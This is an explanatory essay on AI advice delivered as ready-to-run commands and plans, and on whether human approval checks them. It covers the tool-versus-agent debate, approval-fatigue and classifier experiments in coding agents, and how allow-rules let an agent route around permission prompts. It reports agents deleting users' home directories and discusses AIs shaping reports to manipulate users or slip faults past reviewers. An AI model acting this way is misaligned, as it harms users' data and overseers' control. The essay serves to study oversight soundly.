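# AI-generated code, plans and documents run without human inspection

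## When advice arrives ready to run

Many AI systems officially only advise, and a person decides what to do. But the advice is often a finished product, such as a command, a program, a plan with an approve button, or a court order or prescription that lacks only a signature. The person only has to press a key or sign, and many people do so after little or no reading. A system that makes a fair number of mistakes can still be acceptable as an adviser if somebody reads its advice and throws out the bad parts. If nobody does, the mistakes take effect, and the system needs to be about as reliable as one that acts by itself.

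Suppose someone with a nearly full laptop asks an AI system to help free up disk space. The help could take any of four forms.

The system could explain that Docker, a program developers use to run software in sealed packages called containers, tends to leave old data behind, so the owner might check how much space it takes up and consider removing what is no longer in use. Acting on that advice takes some work and some understanding.

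An AI assistant could also supply a command to paste, such as `docker volume prune -af`. A volume stores data that should outlast a container, often a database. Docker never removes volumes automatically, because doing so could destroy data, and by default the command shows the prompt "Are you sure you want to continue?" The `a` option extends the deletion to unused volumes that have been given names, and the `f` option skips the prompt, so deletion begins as soon as the user pastes the line and presses Enter.

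A system can also present a plan and wait for approval. *Using Claude to free 200GB from a full disk* (2026) is a developer's account of using Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, to clear a MacBook that was 98.5% full. Claude Code is a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and changes code and can run commands to do so. In its plan mode, it explored the disk and listed what it would delete and why. The developer approved the plan, and the deletions left the disk 55% full. The commands in the account include the same `docker volume prune -af`, with a warning that it deletes databases. It freed 47.6GB, which the developer thought was "probably" left over from database containers stopped months before. The account mentions no loss. However, the developer's confidence came largely from the AI's own explanation of what was safe to delete, so the approval was a less independent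 check than it might appear.

Finally, the system could carry out the action itself. An agent did so in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, was annoyed that AI agents kept filling the machine's temporary folder with junk, and asked Anthropic's Claude Fable model for a script to clean up after them. *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes what happened next. Fable started an unrequested review of its own design, which triggered a safety filter that moved the job to a lesser model, Opus 4.8. That model wrote a "safe" delete script, meant to touch nothing outside the temporary folder, and tested it on Guillemot's home directory. The restriction failed and the script deleted the files there. Many of them were also on the code-hosting site GitHub, and another AI tool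 pieced together fragments of others.

The explanation, the command and the plan all officially count as advice, and only the agent acts. But the command and the plan are much closer to the agent than to the explanation in how much work they leave for the person. Guillemot had asked for a script, and the agent wrote one and then ran it without anybody deciding that it should.

### The terms

A *runnable artifact* is an output that someone can put into effect unchanged by running, approving, signing or sending it. The pasted command and the plan are runnable artifacts, but the explanation isn't. A system's *nominal role* is its official job, such as advising a person who makes the decision.

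*Inspection* means reading an artifact closely enough to have a real chance of noticing a harmful fault before it takes effect. Even one short line can require careful reading. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted a command that deleted most of a user's Mac when Claude Code ran it: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The `rm -rf` part deletes the listed folders and everything in them without asking. The first three are ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. Someone could read nearly all of the line, find it reasonable, and miss the part that deletes their home directory.

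The *catch rate* of a check is the share of harmful or faulty artifacts that it stops. If twenty scripts each contain a destructive fault and a reviewer rejects fifteen, the reviewer's catch rate is 75%. *Required trust* is how rarely a system must produce harmful output, by accident or by design, for its use to be acceptable. This requirement doesn't depend on how the user feels about the system, and it rises as the catch rate falls and as the possible damage grows.

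| Term | Software | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runnable artifact | A cleanup script | A draft order awaiting a judge's signature | A prescription awaiting a clinician's signature |
| Nominal role | Assistant to a programmer | Research and drafting aid to a judge | Scribe to a clinician |
| Inspection | Working out which folders the script deletes | Looking up the cases that the order cites | Comparing the dose with the patient's weight and other drugs |
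| Catch rate | Share of destructive scripts that the programmer refuses to run | Share of orders with invented citations that the judge sends back | Share of wrong doses that the clinician corrects before signing |
| Required trust | How rarely a destructive script may turn up | How rarely an invented citation may turn up | How rarely a wrong dose may turn up |

The medical examples are close to a product already on the market. Epic, an American company, held more than 42% of the country's acute-care hospital market for medical-records software in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. In February 2026 it released a tool that listens to a patient's visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders based on the conversation. Epic describes the orders in *AI for Clinicians* as waiting for the clinician "to verify, edit as needed, and sign". Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, said that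 providers have to review the drafts and suggested orders before the orders go through. The software can require a signature, but it is much harder to ensure that somebody verified the order first.

Signing an order and running a program are both small acts that put an existing text into effect, and a person can do either without having read the text. English uses one verb for both. Merriam-Webster's entry for *execute* covers doing what gives a deed validity, such as signing it, and causing a computer to perform encoded instructions. In 1934 the English Court of Appeal held a café owner to a sales agreement she had signed for a cigarette machine that jammed. She had not read the small print, but without fraud or misrepresentation, her signature was binding. Consumer law would protect her today, but the general contract rule about signatures still applies, particularly between businesses.

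A computer runs a script immediately and exactly as written, but a signed court order or prescription usually goes through other people, such as a clerk or pharmacist, who may notice a problem.

Two human checks on software are easily confused. In *code review*, a person examines program text before adopting it. In *action approval*, a person allows or refuses one step that an AI agent asks to take, such as running a command. Code review can miss harm from these steps, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the program text. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about both habits. Of the developers who said they carefully read most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often let one or more kinds of action through without looking closely. Among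 the rest, the figure was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference. These are self-reports, so they don't measure how often either check catches a problem, but they suggest that someone can review code carefully and still approve commands without close inspection.

A *silent defect* is a fault that produces no error message and passes the checks the user sees. An *automatic check* is a test, a classifier or a proof checker that accepts or rejects an artifact without a person reading it.

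### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a system can do for a human operator into four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. On the laptop with the full disk, gathering information means finding which folders are large, analysing it means working out which of them nobody uses, choosing an action means deciding what to delete, and carrying it out means deleting it.

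Researchers still use the scheme, including in medicine and law. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* reviews AI tools that help hospitals establish which drugs a patient takes. It classes collecting the medication history as gathering, spotting discrepancies as analysis, and resolving them as choosing. It classes updating the medication list or telling the care team as carrying out, which it treats as beyond the core task. *Algorithms in the court* reports a survey of how fair people would find court decisions with more or less automation at each stage.

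The scheme fits the traditional idea of an adviser, who may help with gathering, analysis and choosing while a human does the rest. (Much of a 2012 dispute over "tool AI", a proposed kind of AI that would only show people plans, was about whether that division makes a system safe.) The division is real to some extent when the recommendation is an explanation. The person has to turn general advice into particular steps, and it is hard to do that without thinking about what the steps will do, so some inspection happens even if nobody sets out to inspect.

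A runnable artifact takes that work away. The command `docker volume prune -af` specifies the chosen action, and entering it carries that action out. Epic's queued order is likewise both a suggestion to the clinician and the document that starts the treatment. The person can still say no, but only a keystroke or a signature now separates choosing from carrying out, and any inspection has to be a separate, deliberate effort. As Parasuraman and colleagues warned, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

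### Two versions of the claim

The thought that the form of the output matters more than the adviser's official role comes in two strengths.

The strong version of the claim is that output format alone determines required trust. If so, two systems that both output scripts must be equally reliable, whether or not a good set of tests checks the script before it runs, and whether the machine is a spare laptop or runs a hospital pharmacy. The claim would be supported by a series of cases in which the checks, the stakes and the chance of undoing the damage all vary while required trust stays the same. One clear pair of cases with the same format and different required trust would refute it. Guillemot's accident is already some evidence against it. The deletion would have done far more damage without the copies on GitHub, and a developer with complete backups can reasonably tolerate a less reliable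 agent than a developer without any. Settings where an automatic check replaces the human reader should be an even better test, because the format stays the same and only the check changes.

The weak version is that format matters because it changes how likely people are to inspect the advice and how soon the advice takes effect. Either of these claims could be false even if the other is true.

The best support for the claim about inspection would be an experiment in which comparable people see the same fault in different formats and catch it at different rates. Observational data are suggestive at most. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, including 1,209 that involved an artifact such as code, a document or an interactive tool. In those 1,209, users did more to direct the work (they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal,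 for instance) but less to question the result. They were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask for the reasoning. The weak version predicts differences in this direction, but they are modest, and many of the artifacts were presumably documents that nobody would run. The researchers also point out that users may have tested the code or shown the draft to a colleague outside the chat, where the researchers could not observe it, and that people may ask for artifacts mainly in tasks where facts matter less.

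Equal catch rates across formats would count against the weak version. So would a difference between formats that was trivial compared with differences between people, workloads or institutions. The survey by Wu and colleagues hints at the second possibility, though it measured delegation here rather than inspection. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. The same survey also offers some support for the weak version. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line listings of changes) less often approved destructive or privileged commands without close review. This may be because having something concrete to read helps, or because careful people read diffs.

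Supporting the weak version's claim about timing requires cases in which someone used the delay between approval and effect to stop a fault. If people have a day to reconsider and never use it, the computer's speed makes no practical difference.

The conventional view, an alternative to both versions, is that a system's nominal role matters most. It would be better supported if people read a script more closely when it came from an official adviser than when an agent was about to run the same script itself, or if institutions paid someone to read a system's output because it was labeled "advisory". Cases where a human is officially responsible for the decision but approves nearly everything unread would count against it.

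## The proposal for an AI that only shows plans

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people build advanced AI as a tool that works out what to do and shows them the answer, but leaves the action to them. The proposal was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and is online as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. Users can change the settings to get a different route, and they do the driving themselves.

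Under the critique's definitions, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other high-scoring actions, while the agent carries out the highest-scoring action.

### The program, line by line

Karnofsky had sketched such a program a year earlier, in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange. The sketch is pseudocode, which is laid out like a program but meant for people to read. Applied to the laptop with the full disk, it would work like this:

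1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a scoring rule. If the request is to free up 150GB without losing anything important, outcomes with plenty of space and no missing files score highest. Karnofsky assumed that this part would understand the speaker about as well as a person would.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop through everything the user could do, such as deleting each possible combination of folders.
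3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts what would happen if somebody took the action. The data is fixed, so the program doesn't go looking for more. Karnofsky thought this was the only part that had to exceed what people and computers could already do.
4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the predicted outcome.
5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` compares that score with the best one so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores the new action as the leader.
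6. `report($leading_action)` shows the winner once the loop has finished. Karnofsky pictured a display like Google Maps that breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions.

Changing only `report` to `execute` would turn this tool into an agent. The tool's extra safety therefore depends on what the user does with the report, which the pseudocode doesn't cover. A commenter under the reposted critique parodied the tool with a version that takes "peace on earth" as its goal and prints "press Enter for achieving peace". That program never acts by itself, but its user doesn't know what pressing Enter will do.

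Karnofsky expected the design to work for several reasons. Nearly all existing software, including Google Search and the chess program Rybka, ran as a tool or could easily do so. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. The program might misread a question, but it would gain nothing by misleading the user, because no part of it tries to maximize anything through what it displays. In the emails, Karnofsky still called such a system "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

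Tallinn worried that someone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and carries it out. Karnofsky compared this to connecting Google Maps to a car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though he later conceded that the master program would probably be easy to write. The idea has also proved tempting, since coding agents work much like Tallinn's loop. In a coding agent, a program gets the next command from a language model, runs it, and sends back the result.

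### Yudkowsky's objection to the last line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Some of the reply concerns the lines before `report`, such as the point that no real planner could try every possible action, so its answer would depend on the shortcuts in its search. But for a person deciding whether to follow a plan, the important objection is to `report` itself, which Yudkowsky wrote "isn't exactly a trivial step either".

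Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, advises a player to move a pawn or lose the game. The player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that a formula has scored, and nobody can read that. A short explanation would be easier to follow but would leave out most of the calculation.

Yudkowsky's other example is a planner that recommends a DNA sequence, supposedly for a protein that cures cancer. Whether the protein works depends on the shape it folds into, and a person can't determine the shape by reading the sequence. In both examples the user understands the instruction but has to take the reason for it on trust.

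People can still check the advice without following the reasoning. A chess player can look at how often the program wins, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells. But a good record is weak evidence about the first plan of a new kind, and a laboratory test helps only if it is safe to run.

Yudkowsky argued that the obvious remedy, requiring plans to be understandable, creates its own problems because it changes what the program has to optimize. In Karnofsky's version, the program scores what would happen if somebody took an action. A program that must also make the user understand the plan has to predict how the user will react to different explanations and choose an explanation accordingly. The report then becomes an action that the program selects for its effect on the user.

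The reply illustrates this with an example from a forum commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports, with 99.999% confidence, that there is no cure and the patient will soon die. The patient despairs and dies by suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction came true. Scoring the program on the outcome rather than on accuracy would let it tell the patient something false that led to what it counted as a good result. Scoring it on the patient's happiness would reward it for persuading the patient to take drugs.

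In the forum thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a defender of tool AI answered that a tool would keep the choice of answer separate from the choice of how to present it, so nothing would pick the wording for its effect. That seems right for a map, where a fixed rule draws the route as a line, but it is harder for a long plan. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that the best plan will seldom read "cure all diseases". It will involve funding one laboratory, emailing a certain politician, or probably "type this sequence of commands". Something has to condense these steps into a description that people can judge, and Armstrong argued that the rules for a good summary would need as much care as an agent's goals. Claude Code's plan for clearing the MacBook came with a summary of this kind.

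Armstrong did see one real advantage in having people carry out the plan: they will stop if it begins with killing somebody called Abdul and then somebody called Beatrice. But he feared that a very capable tool would tend to produce plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late, since a plan that people abandon halfway doesn't achieve its goal. The advantage also depends on people working through the plan slowly enough to notice what it is doing. Drivers using Google Maps can usually spot a bad direction, such as a turn into a river, before they follow it. A script can delete a folder before its user has read the first line of output. Google Maps is therefore a misleading model for software that outputs scripts, and the difference supports the weak version's claim about timing.

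### Can anyone check a powerful plan?

Yudkowsky later made a more general argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. The list is on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called. It uses the term "pivotal" for an act large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Points 28 to 30 concern checking, and they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

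1. The AI is smarter than people in the area where they use it, so it searches options they don't consider, and they can't foresee all the consequences of its output.
2. The output takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting it whether the consequences will be good.
3. A plan for a pivotal act that people can't already carry out must use facts that the AI has worked out and they haven't.
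4. People who lack those facts can't work out everything the plan would do.

Therefore, no output is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by people before they use it.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, and chess programs already satisfy it in chess. But it concerns unaided human minds and *all* the consequences. A useful check only has to catch the seriously harmful consequences often enough, and people can use tests, instruments and other software to catch them.

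The second premise is most convincing for plans that affect living things or whole societies. It applies to human inventions too. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants understood why they worked, but nobody realized for more than forty years that they could damage the ozone layer. Regulators approve new drugs without tracing every consequence, after trials on a few people and then on more. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's plan is worse because the AI may be trying to fool its users, and may choose a plan in which the trial itself does the damage. A small test would not help in one scenario in *AGI Ruin*, where somebody mixes mail-order proteins in a beaker without knowing that an AI designed them, and the proteins form a microscopic factory that leads to everyone's death.

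For some outputs, the second premise is false. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply contains an example, though he used it to make a different point. Researchers took about thirty years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube and that some positions need that many, yet anyone can check a proposed solution by turning the cube. Machine-checked proofs, in which a small program verifies every step, are also easier to check than to find.

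The same objection applies to the move from the third premise to the fourth. A fact can be very hard to discover but easy to confirm once somebody points it out. *AGI Ruin* replies that people in the thirteenth century could look at a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because they didn't know the physics. That is true, but if they built one, they could feel the cold air. They would have had much more trouble establishing that the machine did nothing else.

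It is often easy to check that a plan achieves its goal. Checking that it does no serious harm along the way can be harder than finding the plan, because it means considering everything the plan might affect. Turning a Rubik's Cube has no side effects, so the first check is enough. After running `docker volume prune -af`, anyone can see how much space it has freed, but to know beforehand that it will destroy nothing valuable, the owner has to know what is in every unused volume.

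Yudkowsky's argument shows that reading a plan can't establish its safety if the plan has open-ended effects and depends on knowledge that the user lacks. His claim that *no* pivotal output is checkable is stronger. *AGI Ruin* supports it partly by noting that people have looked for a pivotal act weak enough to be safe and haven't found one, which is some evidence but far from a proof. The argument also doesn't apply to a cleanup script that the user could check but doesn't bother to read.

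### An AI without goals

A more recent proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), goes further than Karnofsky's in trying to remove goals from the system. It describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. The system would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct by averaging over the theories.

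In the example of the full laptop, such a system would answer questions instead of producing a command. If asked whether deleting a certain folder would destroy a file the owner needs, it might give a probability of 30%. The owner would still have to decide what to delete. A Scientist AI used this way has no best action to report, unlike Karnofsky's program, which searches for one and reports it.

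According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, in the sense of preferring one outcome in the world to another. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence. Its only actions would be to report probabilities. Several features are meant to keep goals out:

- Training adjusts the system to explain a fixed body of data and never rewards it for what happens after somebody reads an answer.
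- Each question has a single correct probability given the data, so the system has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

The paper is a research plan, so nobody yet knows how well these measures would work in a powerful system. It describes several ways they could fail. Even a pure question-answerer affects the world through the people who use its answers, and a prediction can help make itself true. If users ask for action plans, some of the risks of goal-seeking could return. A user could also build an agent like Tallinn's master program by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

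For such cases, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail in which another copy of the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an output violates at least one plausible reading of the safety rules. The system would withhold the output if the estimate was too high. This check is automatic and could also be applied to systems with goals.

In the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that if people act on the system's advice in any way, "then it's an agent". Another replied that whether a system is an agent depends on how developers train it, not on what users do with it afterwards. The reasoning is that an agent's outputs are worrying because they are selected to cause a certain outcome even if people try to prevent it, so they have to change with how people will respond. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, selects its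 answers for something like truth, which doesn't depend on what the listener does next.

If a user secretly did the opposite of whatever the system recommended, an agent that knew this and wanted a folder deleted would recommend keeping it. A truthful oracle would give this user the same answer as anyone else. So, leaving aside self-fulfilling predictions, as the commenter did, acting on an oracle's output doesn't turn the oracle into an agent.

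Other participants thought the paper drew the line too sharply. One pointed out that a program that only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves, even though the program itself hasn't changed. Another observed that many people would ask an oracle what code to put into their robot, "and then you just put the code into the robot". If that code is faulty, the robot will malfunction whether or not the oracle counts as an agent.

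Whether developers can keep goals out of an AI at all is also disputed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their makers intend. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default. It is less clearly a problem for the Scientist AI, which would be trained differently.

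### Goals and checking are separate questions

Much of this dispute conflates whether a system has goals with whether anybody checks its output. A system without goals can still do damage if nobody checks what it produces. Nothing suggests that the model whose faulty script wiped Guillemot's home directory had the goal of deleting the files. A system with harmful goals may do little damage if its output must pass a good enough check before it is used.

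Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that he had tried to work out exactly what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion", and hadn't got far in stating it precisely. Part of the answer is simple arithmetic. Let *h* be the share of a system's outputs that are harmful and *c* the catch rate of the check. The share that is harmful and takes effect is *h*(1 − *c*). If the most that people can accept is *t*, the system is good enough only when

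*h* ≤ *t* / (1 − *c*).

Suppose people can accept one destructive script in 10,000 taking effect. If a reviewer catches 75% of them, the system may produce one in 2,500. If nobody reads the scripts, *c* is zero and the limit is one in 10,000, so a system limited to `report` has to be as reliable as an agent that runs the scripts itself with `execute`.

Removing goals helps with *h*, because it removes the harm that a system would cause on purpose. It also helps protect *c*, because a system trying to get something past a reviewer can choose faults that the reviewer is likely to miss, and a catch rate measured on accidental faults would then be too high. But removing goals does not make anyone read the output.

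The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. The essay's main example is Karnofsky's own, Google Maps, whose directions so many drivers follow that they become "appendages" of the software and change the traffic it is meant to predict. The essay doesn't measure how much checking declines. If checking does decline, a tool's good record gradually lowers *c*, and the tool then has to be more reliable than it was when people still read its plans.

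## Approval prompts for commands that coding agents want to run

Coding agents are a good place to measure how much people check, because many of them wait for a person to approve or reject a command before running it. In principle, this is the arrangement Karnofsky wanted, but how much protection it gives depends on whether people read the commands.

### How an agent asks

In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Read-only commands, such as listing a folder's contents, usually run without a prompt. For other commands, Anthropic's documentation shows a box with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about similar commands, approve it and switch to automatic approval,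 or refuse.

An approval prompt shows the command but doesn't list what it will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents mishandle files, gives `python3 setup.py` as an example. The command looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in `setup.py` run, and the user has to open that file to find out what the code does. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in existing products show a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a preview of changed lines or an outline of a plan. Programmers can often judge such a line, but most other people can't.

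### How users stop being asked

The easiest way to get fewer prompts is to choose "don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in the project's settings that applies to every later session in that project. A rule saved for `npm test` covers any command that begins with those two words.

Users can also write such allow-rules themselves, with an asterisk standing for any text. `Bash(git log *)` permits only commands that display a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` permits everything the version-control program git can do, including discarding unsaved work. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` permits any Python program, even one the agent just wrote, so an agent that would need approval to delete a folder directly could delete it from a Python script without asking.

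Bypass mode goes furthest and skips nearly all the prompts. Anthropic's documentation recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent can't do damage.

All of these are popular. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for commands by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
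- 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice".
- 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent a way around the prompts; otherwise, about half did.

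A quarter of sessions began with essentially no human check on commands. Some of these presumably ran in sealed-off environments, where that is sensible, but others did not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble and found that in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. The risk can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many uneventful sessions used the same setting, but they show that people use it where there is something to lose.

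### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people who still see permission prompts read them. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

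The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model) judges each command in place of the user, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention is called *approval fatigue*, and it is understandable. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes ten seconds, a user would have to read for nearly three hours, in the middle of other work, for each dangerous command found.

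But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they had picked up the habit of clicking in earlier work, or perhaps a single line of text is a poor way to show danger. The decline could also be partly due to differences between the testers who saw early prompts and those who saw late ones. Someone who approves everything instantly reaches a fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads, so unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, fast clickers would have received a disproportionate share of the late prompts.

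Using both checks together sounds like an obvious improvement. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

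Together the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the classifier misses are also hard for people to spot.

The previous section's formula, *h* ≤ *t* / (1 − *c*), turns these catch rates into limits on how often an agent may propose a dangerous command. As in the example there, the limit for an agent that nobody checks is one command in 10,000. If the user catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the limit rises only slightly, to one in about 8,600. With the classifier instead, it is one in about 1,100, and with both checks it is one in about 1,045. The output is a command in every case, yet the required trust varies roughly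 ninefold with the check, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim about format. The results also count against the conventional view, since an agent that officially needs a human's permission would have to be nearly as reliable as one that doesn't.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want this result, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval does more work and increases use of the product. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users finished about 25% more sets of code changes. The company chose the comparison and published it in the announcement of a product change. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes the result somewhat more credible, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance. Even so, a replication by a group with no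 commercial interest would be very valuable.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if the test environment had been ruined. Some evidence suggests that people are less careful in such conditions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the detailed questions. Of those 107, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. So 13.6% may well be too low for a developer whose own files are at risk. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, but this effect was probably smaller.

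A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than many real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Auto mode's classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. No human catch rate exists for these cases, and a fair one would be difficult to get, since some were included because an employee refused them.

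Human approval can do better than 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people from outside the software industry who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, and the group blocked 59.6% of these. The figure is about 68% if one of the seven, a phone call to the airport that nearly everybody allowed, is left out.

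Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words, including the recipient or the amount of money. That fits the weak version of the claim, since people seem to inspect better when they can see from the prompt what will happen. But there were only 18 prompts, and judging them was the participants' whole task rather than an interruption to other work. Noticing a destructive command also takes more knowledge than declining a lounge pass, which is partly a matter of taste. The two experiments differ in so many ways that the gap between their results can't be attributed to the wording.

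Anthropic also has evidence from real use. Its safety systems flag some sessions for review, and in May and June 2026 it had an AI model re-grade flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. The model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

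This comparison is weaker than the experiment because flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, but the safety systems flagged 381 sessions in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, most of the extra ones for trivial reasons. The seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. People who chose auto mode before it was the default may also have given their agents different kinds of work. The figures are compatible with auto mode being safer but don't establish it on their own.

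### Why rejecting is not the same as reading

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company reported 93% in an article from March. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people approve commands by reflex and review plans more carefully.

Users may be approving commands without reading them, but rejection rates can't show it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reader who refuses only dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of them, and somebody who never reads will approve 100%. Both rates are above the 97% that Anthropic observed. A good agent should have a high approval rate whether or not its user is paying attention. The increase from 93% to 97% could likewise come from less reading, better commands, or users who reject more commands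 moving to other modes.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. The option on the plan prompt is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user who reads the plan closely and finds a danger will choose this option, but so will one who skims the first line and remembers another feature they wanted. Rejecting a command is more disruptive because, unless the user adds a comment, the agent normally stops until it gets a new instruction.

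Finally, allow-rules change which commands reach the user. Someone who has exempted routine commands sees prompts for more unusual ones on average, so their rejection rate isn't comparable with that of someone who is prompted for every command.

The experiment avoids these problems because the right answer was known in advance. Every tester who read and understood the swapped prompt should have refused it. To learn how well people judge plans, researchers would have to plant faults in them in the same way.

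If the testers would have refused about 3% of ordinary commands, as users in general do according to the usage figures, then their 13.6% refusal rate for the dangerous command was several times higher, so some of them were evidently reading the prompts.

### What developers say about their own habits

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

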